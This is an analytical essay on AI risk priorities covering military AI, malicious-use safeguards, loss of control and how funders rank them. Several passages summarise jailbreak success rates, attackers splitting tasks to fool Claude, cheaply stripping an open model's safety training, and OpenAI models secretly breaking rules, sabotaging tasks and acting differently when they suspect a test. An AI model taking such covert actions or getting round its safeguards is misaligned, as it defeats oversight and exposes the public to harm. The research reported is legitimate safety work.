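Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 the company asked for a rehearing, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

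The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is a serious problem for private restraint, because a company can enforce a limit on military use only if it keeps some control over the model, and here that control became a reason to exclude the company. But the Pentagon's concern is reasonable. Few people would want a supplier to be able to switch off an army's software during a battle, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful weapons a country uses.

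Competition weakens private limits further. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI said that its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published rules this out only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Tan reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and that the government had not published the new version by late September. If the new directive requires less human control, OpenAI's limit may apply in fewer cases.

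In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, but other contractors continued the work. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Refusals like these can delay a project and force a public argument, as Anthropic's did, but they have not stopped an army from getting what it wanted. They also do little to limit cheap drones, which can run on small programs that no leading AI company supplies.

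### Safeguards against malicious use

AI companies have more control over what the public does with their models. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who seem to be planning harm.

The evidence is strongest for the filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of Claude on 10,000 prompts written to get around its safeguards. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. Of the 339 people who tried over several days, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every question.

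The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. One such method can be enough, since attackers can share it. Finding one was getting harder, though. For biological misuse, it took the experts about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of work would put off a casual user but probably not a determined group with the right skills.

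Attackers can also hide what they are doing. The hackers Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in 2025 told Claude they worked for a security company, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. This kind of deception is hard to detect with a filter that checks each request separately.

Developers can also restrict who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. This makes sense for cyberattacks because a repaired flaw stays repaired. It is less useful for biological attacks because nobody can remove the human body's vulnerabilities in a few months, although that time could be used to work on vaccines and detection.

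All of these measures work less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot watch how people use a downloaded model or close their accounts, and users can retrain it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data. This protection held through 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, a far better result than earlier methods had achieved. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with a search engine could get around part of the protection.

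The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, which can limit how many deaths a company's safeguards prevent. Suppose a new AI ability would add 100 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent 90 percent of them. Over two years, they would prevent 180 of 200 deaths. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after six months and every attacker switched to it, the safeguards would prevent only 45. Making them perfect would raise this to 50, while delaying the open-weight model by another six months would raise it to 90.

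Screening DNA orders remains useful even when someone uses an open-weight model, because they still need physical material. Many suppliers voluntarily compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but they don't always do this well. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a test in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

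AI could make screening harder by redesigning toxins so that their sequences look unfamiliar. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that existing software missed many such designs. Within months, they and the software's makers developed a patch that caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Another difficulty, as the MIT test suggests, is getting every supplier to screen at all. American rules from 2024 applied only to buyers with federal research money, and in 2025 the White House ordered officials to rewrite them.

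Biosecurity experts expected model safeguards and compulsory screening together to remove most of the risk that AI adds. Evidence since then suggests they were right about what the tools can do, but their forecast assumed that the law would require screening.

### Loss of control

Alignment research has also reduced how often two OpenAI models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or sabotaging a task. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught the models principles against deception and trained them to reason about these before acting. The measured rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other.

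That is a reduction of about 97 percent, the same as for DNA screening. It is much weaker evidence, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, while a toxin's sequence stays the same. After the training, the models' outputs more often mentioned a possible test, and the researchers showed that such awareness itself makes covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

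Safety laws have mostly produced information, such as the safety plans and incident reports that California has required since January 2026. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a model to meet a reliability standard before release, and nobody knows how to write a good one. But legislators passed both laws within a few years of the first serious public concern about advanced AI, faster than the talks in Geneva have moved.

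### How to tell whether the work succeeds

The three kinds of work produce different evidence of success:

| Risk | What people can measure | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Countries that join, weapons destroyed, civilians killed | Wars that would have started without the agreement |
| Malicious use | Hours needed to defeat a safeguard, share of dangerous orders caught | Attackers who use other models or suppliers |
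| Loss of control | Rate of deception or disobedience in tests | Behaviour when a model does not suspect a test |

People could judge a treaty against drone massacres by counting victims, much as they judge the landmine treaty. No similar measure would work for escalation, because if autonomous weapons made a great-power war slightly more likely and a treaty reversed that, no one could detect either change by watching events.

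An effort with a poor record can still be worth funding. In the earlier invented example, autonomous weapons raised the chance of a great-power war by a tenth, causing 5.5 million deaths in expectation. Suppose a treaty would remove a quarter of that danger, and a campaign raises the chance of such a treaty by one percentage point. The campaign would then save 13,750 lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly fail. Given what happened in Geneva, one might put the gain at a tenth of a point, which would still save 1,375 lives. These estimates assume that autonomous weapons make war more likely, which remains unproven. Someone who funds DNA screening also has to guess how many attacks there will be, but at least knows that the screening works.

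### Whether weapons treaties are practice for governing advanced AI

Aguirre argues that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing advanced AI, which could be true even if the treaty achieved little directly. Sceptics fear that a vague or unworkable treaty would use up goodwill that governments will need later. Aguirre does not think goodwill runs out this way, and expects one agreement to make the next easier.

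History partly supports Aguirre. Governments and activists learned from the landmine campaign how to write a ban without the major powers, and in 2008 many of them did it again for cluster munitions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972. In both cases, though, the later agreement involved many of the same parties and a similar kind of weapon.

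Advanced AI differs from autonomous weapons in who builds it and which countries matter most. Private companies build the most capable models, largely for commercial customers, so a treaty that binds armies would not reach most of the work. Russia could block agreement in the Geneva talks, but it plays a small part in developing advanced AI, where the United States and China matter most. Verification would also differ. An inspector cannot see the software in a drone, but training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity at a few large sites, which are much easier to find and count. The hardest technical problem in governing advanced AI may therefore be largely unrelated to the hardest one in Geneva.

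The European Union, California and New York all passed laws on advanced AI without a weapons treaty to learn from, which also counts against the claim. Aguirre could answer that these laws are domestic or regional, and that an agreement between rival powers is much harder to practise.

If so, the practice has to involve those rivals. The statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is far more limited than the treaty campaigners want, but it came from the two governments that any agreement on advanced AI would need. They would probably learn more from a rule for autonomous ships in the South China Sea, with some way for each side to check the other, than from a ban that the United States refuses to join.

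## How career advisers, funders and research groups rank the risks

Career advisers and grantmakers have to tell people where to work or give before anyone knows how likely a war is or whether a treaty would prevent it. Their rankings differ widely, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they sort the same dangers into different categories.

### Putting loss of control first

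80,000 Hours has ranked advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as its top issues since 2016. In early 2026, three problems headed its list: AI systems that gain power while misaligned with human values, people who use AI to seize or entrench power, and catastrophic pandemics. 80,000 Hours describes these three as "nearly tied" in its career guide. The list has no separate entry for autonomous weapons, but the next group, emerging problems, includes the use of AI to create new weapons. Great-power conflict ranks lower, ahead of factory farming and global health.

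The organisation says it ranks the risks in this order because it thinks AI that matches people at most tasks could arrive within a decade, that the result could be as bad as extinction, and that few people are working to prevent that outcome. It also gives great weight to future generations and is willing to back work that may well achieve nothing.

Power concentration ranks high largely because it is neglected. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (June 2025), 80,000 Hours says it is uncertain how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs could be. But so few people work on them that it thinks they might deserve a newcomer's time even more than AI takeover does. In the same update, it merged nuclear weapons into great-power conflict, so that category would include a nuclear war that began with a clash between autonomous weapons.

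80,000 Hours lists malicious use in two places. Its most dangerous form, an engineered pandemic, is in the top three, while "AI misuse" is listed as an emerging problem. The second entry alone therefore doesn't show that 80,000 Hours considers malicious use a minor concern.

80,000 Hours also explains how the order would change under other values. If it cared only about people alive today but still expected AI to transform the world by around 2030, "AI-related risks and biorisks would plausibly still be our top issues". If it also dropped that expectation, along with its focus on catastrophes and its openness to uncertain projects, AI would stand out less and global health might come first. The belief that AI will soon transform the world therefore seems to affect this ranking more than concern for future generations does.

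80,000 Hours no longer publishes scores for its ranking, so readers cannot see which estimate would have to change for great-power conflict to rank higher. In the forum thread *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, it explained that its rough calculations had not really driven its views and that the numbers suggested more precision than they had.

Agreement between 80,000 Hours and large funders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 80,000 Hours draws on advice from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has been its largest funder.

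### Putting war first

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, has made the fullest case to donors for working on military AI. *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022) argued that the main danger is a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one. Founders Pledge's published summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", which is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. These weapons speed up decisions, make accidents harder to foresee and encourage rivals to compete, which could make several larger disasters more likely.

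Ruhl gave three reasons for calling the subject neglected even though "killer robots" are famous. The largest campaigns focus on humanitarian harm, the few people who study escalation have little money, and the most popular remedy, a ban, is not the most tractable. The last reason is about how well people spend the existing money, not how much there is. Ruhl advised donors to focus on the states most likely to use these weapons and to fund confidence-building measures.

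Founders Pledge acted on this advice in 2023 with a grant of $100,000 to CNAS, and another fund gave the same amount at its suggestion. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the resulting workshop, where officials, officers and AI experts played through a crisis in the South China Sea. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. The work also found a gap in a 2014 agreement between the United States and China on military encounters, which defines "military vessel" in a way that seems to leave out ships without crews. Negotiators could fix that without deciding whether to ban any of these systems.

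In 2023, Founders Pledge also thought that military AI might be more tractable than general AI safety in policy circles, because American officials already treat it as a matter of national security. American diplomats have since resisted a treaty, but this does not refute that view, since Ruhl had advised against relying on one.

In 2026 Matt Lerner, head of research at the charity Founders Pledge, wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* that the danger had moved closer. He cites the US military's new Autonomous Warfare Command and an estimate that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for about $1,000, compared with the $400 Aguirre had predicted. Pilots still fly most of those drones, so the estimate doesn't show that autonomous drones kill cheaply. Lerner also cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75 percent chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside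 a military conflict before 2035. An attack of that size has little to do with nuclear escalation, which was the main reason for Ruhl's ranking.

Founders Pledge's own grants have reflected concern about war more than concern about autonomous weapons. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, its fund for global catastrophic risks gave $1.67 million to ten projects that year, none of them described as mainly about autonomous weapons. About $690,000 went to three projects on nuclear dangers. Much of the rest paid for talks and research on advanced AI and on AI combined with biology, and one grant of $100,000 added AI to a course for arms-control negotiators. The fund still had $7.5 million available in early December 2025, after a strong end to its fundraising year, so a lack of money was not the only constraint, and Ruhl had also reported a shortage of qualified people.

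The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, also puts war first, but among a narrower set of dangers. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers only catastrophes that people cause by the way they use AI:

| Type of catastrophe | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| War | High | Moderate |
| Stable worldwide totalitarianism | Moderate to high | Low |
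| Decay, in which society becomes ever more fragile | Moderate to low | High |

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* gives two reasons for the concern about war. New technologies have often done their worst damage in wars, and AI could soon improve some very destructive weapons, mostly biological weapons and cyberweapons. The group considers autonomous drones less urgent because hardware limits them, and it thinks automated command systems might even lower the risk of catastrophe in some scenarios by making decisions more careful. Its ranking therefore supports work on war much more than work on autonomous weapons.

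Martin warns that the scores rest on intuition rather than rigorous evidence. The study also leaves out takeover by AI systems, so it does not show whether war is more dangerous than loss of control.

### Working on weapons and advanced AI together

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on both autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Aguirre's case for doing so is partly strategic, since the weapons could start a war and a treaty could be practice for later agreements. The institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which has 5,218 signatures, argues instead on moral grounds that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life. Someone who accepts that has a reason to oppose these weapons even if they would never kill many people. But the moral argument cannot show that opposing them deserves funding ahead of work on pandemics, because it does not depend on how many people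 die.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety described four sources of catastrophe without ranking them: malicious use, an AI race between countries or companies, accidents in careless organisations, and rogue AIs. One reason to consider them together is that a race could lead to rogue AIs by pushing armies and companies to hand over control before their systems are safe. Their proposed remedies include restricting access to dangerous models, coordinating internationally, and assigning about 30 percent of research staff to safety.

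An unranked list of risks is useful to a government, which can regulate laboratories and negotiate with rivals at the same time, but less useful to a donor who can make only one grant.

### People and money in each field

No one publishes a consistent count of the people and money in these fields. The available figures cover different years and different kinds of spending:

| Field | People or organisations | Money |
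|---|---|---|
| All risks from AI | Fewer than 10,000 people | No figure |
| AI alignment and control | About 1,000 people | About 1 billion dollars a year |
| AI-enabled concentration of power | Tens of people | No figure |
| Worst-case pandemics | No figure | About 1 billion dollars a year from philanthropy, probably under 10 billion in total |
| Campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons | 301 organisations | 1.2 million Swiss francs of income in late 2025 |
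| Confidence-building measures for military AI | No figure | 200,000 dollars for the CNAS project |
| Nuclear risk | No figure | 5.44 million dollars from one group of funders |

The first four rows are rough estimates by 80,000 Hours. On its problem list, for example, the organisation puts spending on engineered pandemics at only $1 billion to $2 billion a year. None of these rows covers malicious use of AI alone, since DNA screening and disease monitoring also protect against attacks and outbreaks that don't involve AI.

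The campaign's income figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. The coalition began operating as an independent body in August 2025 and spent about 480,000 francs by the end of the year. Before that, it gave members $232,280 in small grants for work in 26 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). These sums understate the effort because members such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have their own staff and budgets. Even so, the coalition's central budget is tiny for a campaign trying to change US and Russian policy.

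The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $45.2 million in contributions, none of it restricted by donors. That is far more than the coalition received, but the total does not show how much went to work on weapons. If even 5 percent did, the institute alone spent about $2.3 million on that work.

The figure for nuclear risk comes from the first round of grants by a consortium that Founders Pledge and three other funders set up in 2025. Nearly 500 applicants competed for 12 grants. This suggests that the field could use more money than it gets, though many of the rejected projects may have been poor. Work on military AI can compete for the same grants as work on nuclear weapons, which makes the two fields hard to separate.

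### Defence budgets

Military spending on AI should not count as work on the risks when judging how neglected they are. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites estimates that this spending doubled worldwide from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Nearly all of it presumably pays for systems that find targets faster or analyse more intelligence, and such spending can make the problem larger.

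Armies have good reasons to pay for some kinds of safety, because commanders want weapons that work and a drone that attacks its own side is useless. They have much less reason to adopt measures that also protect the enemy, such as sharing information about accidents or slowing a system down so that leaders on both sides have time to think. One army would carry the burden, while everyone who might die in the war would benefit. Private donors can help by paying for research and unofficial talks that neither government would start by itself.

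AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that there is no evidence that military AI meets even basic principles of safety engineering, and that the AI safety debate has ignored the subject. The first claim is hard to assess because armies may run secret tests. The second applies more to the list at 80,000 Hours than to the Future of Life Institute or CAIS. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue more modestly that researchers have studied AI's effects on military decisions too little, given how fast armies are adopting AI.

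Nobody has published what share of these budgets goes to preventing accidents and escalation, but even 1 percent of the 2023 total would be $92 million, or 460 times the cost of the CNAS project.

### A worked comparison

With these figures one can compare the next million dollars for each risk, using the formula for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Only people alive today count in this version:

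| | Military AI and nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 3.8 to 10.6 million | 7.3 to 98 million | 45 to 320 million |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Present spending per year | 10 million dollars | 1.5 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars |
| Lives saved by an extra million dollars a year | 3,800 to 10,600 | 490 to 6,500 | 450 to 3,200 |

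The low death tolls in the table come from the superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament, and the high ones come from the specialists'. In both, extinction counts as 8.2 billion deaths and any smaller catastrophe as a tenth of that. The tolls for military AI are based on the assumption that it adds a tenth to the danger of nuclear war, as in Aguirre's example. The tolls for loss of control are too high because they come from the forecasts for all AI catastrophes.

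The middle rows involve more guesswork. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, doubling the resources for a problem might reduce its damage by 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy, but by only 1 percent where it is slow. Pandemics get 10 percent here because screening and other defences have worked in tests. The $10 million for military AI is a guess at what people spend on preventing escalation. With the superforecasters' figures, the calculation for military AI is

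$$3.8 \text{ million} \times 1\% \times \frac{1 \text{ million dollars}}{10 \text{ million dollars}} = 3{,}800 \text{ lives}$$

for an extra million dollars every year until 2100.

Military AI ranks first with either group's forecasts, despite having the smallest death toll in the table, because so little money goes to it. If 1 percent of military AI budgets counted as work on the problem, present spending would be about $100 million instead of $10 million. The result would fall to between 380 and 1,060 lives, and military AI would rank last with either group's forecasts. Pandemics take first place from it once the estimate of present spending passes about $16 million with the specialists' figures, or about $78 million with the superforecasters' figures.

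A tenfold error in another input would have the same effect. Military AI might add a hundredth to the danger of nuclear war instead of a tenth, or doubling the resources might solve only 0.1 percent of the problem. If Bogosian is right that automation makes escalation less likely, there are no added deaths to prevent. Present spending is the only one of these inputs that researchers could simply measure.

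Caring about future generations changes the order less than one might expect. If only extinction counts, military AI's lead over loss of control shrinks from a factor of 8 (superforecasters) or 3 (specialists) to just under 2 for both. Loss of control then moves ahead if present spending on military AI safety exceeds about $20 million. With the specialists' figures, pandemics come first even without that change. The tournament asked only about deaths, so these numbers leave out a future in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems. Anyone who considers that outcome likely has a reason to rank loss of control higher.

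The advantage of a small field also disappears as the field grows. Even if every assumption in the table were right, the table would justify spending up to a few tens of millions of dollars a year on military AI before other work became a better use of the money. It would not justify moving a billion dollars, or most of the people who work on alignment, into the field.

### Real conflicts and different categories

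Many of the apparent disagreements disappear when one follows a single danger through each organisation's categories:

| | Autonomous weapons | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | No entry; closest to great-power conflict | Engineered pandemics, or AI misuse | Top three |
| Founders Pledge | Threat multiplier for war | Grants on AI and biology | Grants for talks on advanced AI |
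| Center on Long-Term Risk | War, or decay if terrorists use them | War, or decay if terrorists cause it | Outside the study |
| CAIS | AI race | Malicious use | Rogue AIs |

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control highest and the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks war highest, but they do not contradict each other, because Martin never compared war with loss of control. CAIS lists terrorist drones under the AI race and engineered pandemics under malicious use, although both would be deliberate attacks. It also counts releasing an AI agent with destructive goals as malicious use, even if nobody can stop the agent afterwards, though others could reasonably call that loss of control.

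80,000 Hours and Martin disagree more substantially about power concentration. 80,000 Hours places it well above great-power conflict, while Martin considers worldwide totalitarianism less plausible than war and no more severe. They differ partly because 80,000 Hours gives neglected problems higher priority and Martin does not. Martin's category is also narrower, since it excludes a small group seizing one powerful country without ruling the world. Even with the same definitions, the two would probably disagree about which danger is greater.

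Founders Pledge and the Center on Long-Term Risk disagree about whether hardware will hold back autonomous drones. The number of drones in Ukraine supports Founders Pledge's view on supply, but it does not settle whether drones could cause an existential catastrophe, which is what Martin was trying to judge.

The groups disagree most about what to do. Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute want a binding treaty, while Founders Pledge would leave pursuing the ban to others and work with the few countries most likely to fight each other. The outcome in Geneva supports Founders Pledge's doubts about winning over the United States and Russia, but a donor who mainly fears massacres still has reason to support the campaign for a treaty.

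How high great-power conflict ranks also depends on whom the advice is for. 80,000 Hours advises many people, most of whom have not yet specialised, while Founders Pledge's fund made ten grants in a year. 80,000 Hours says that an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem. An experienced arms-control negotiator could follow that advice by working on rules for autonomous ships and still agree that most new graduates should choose something else.
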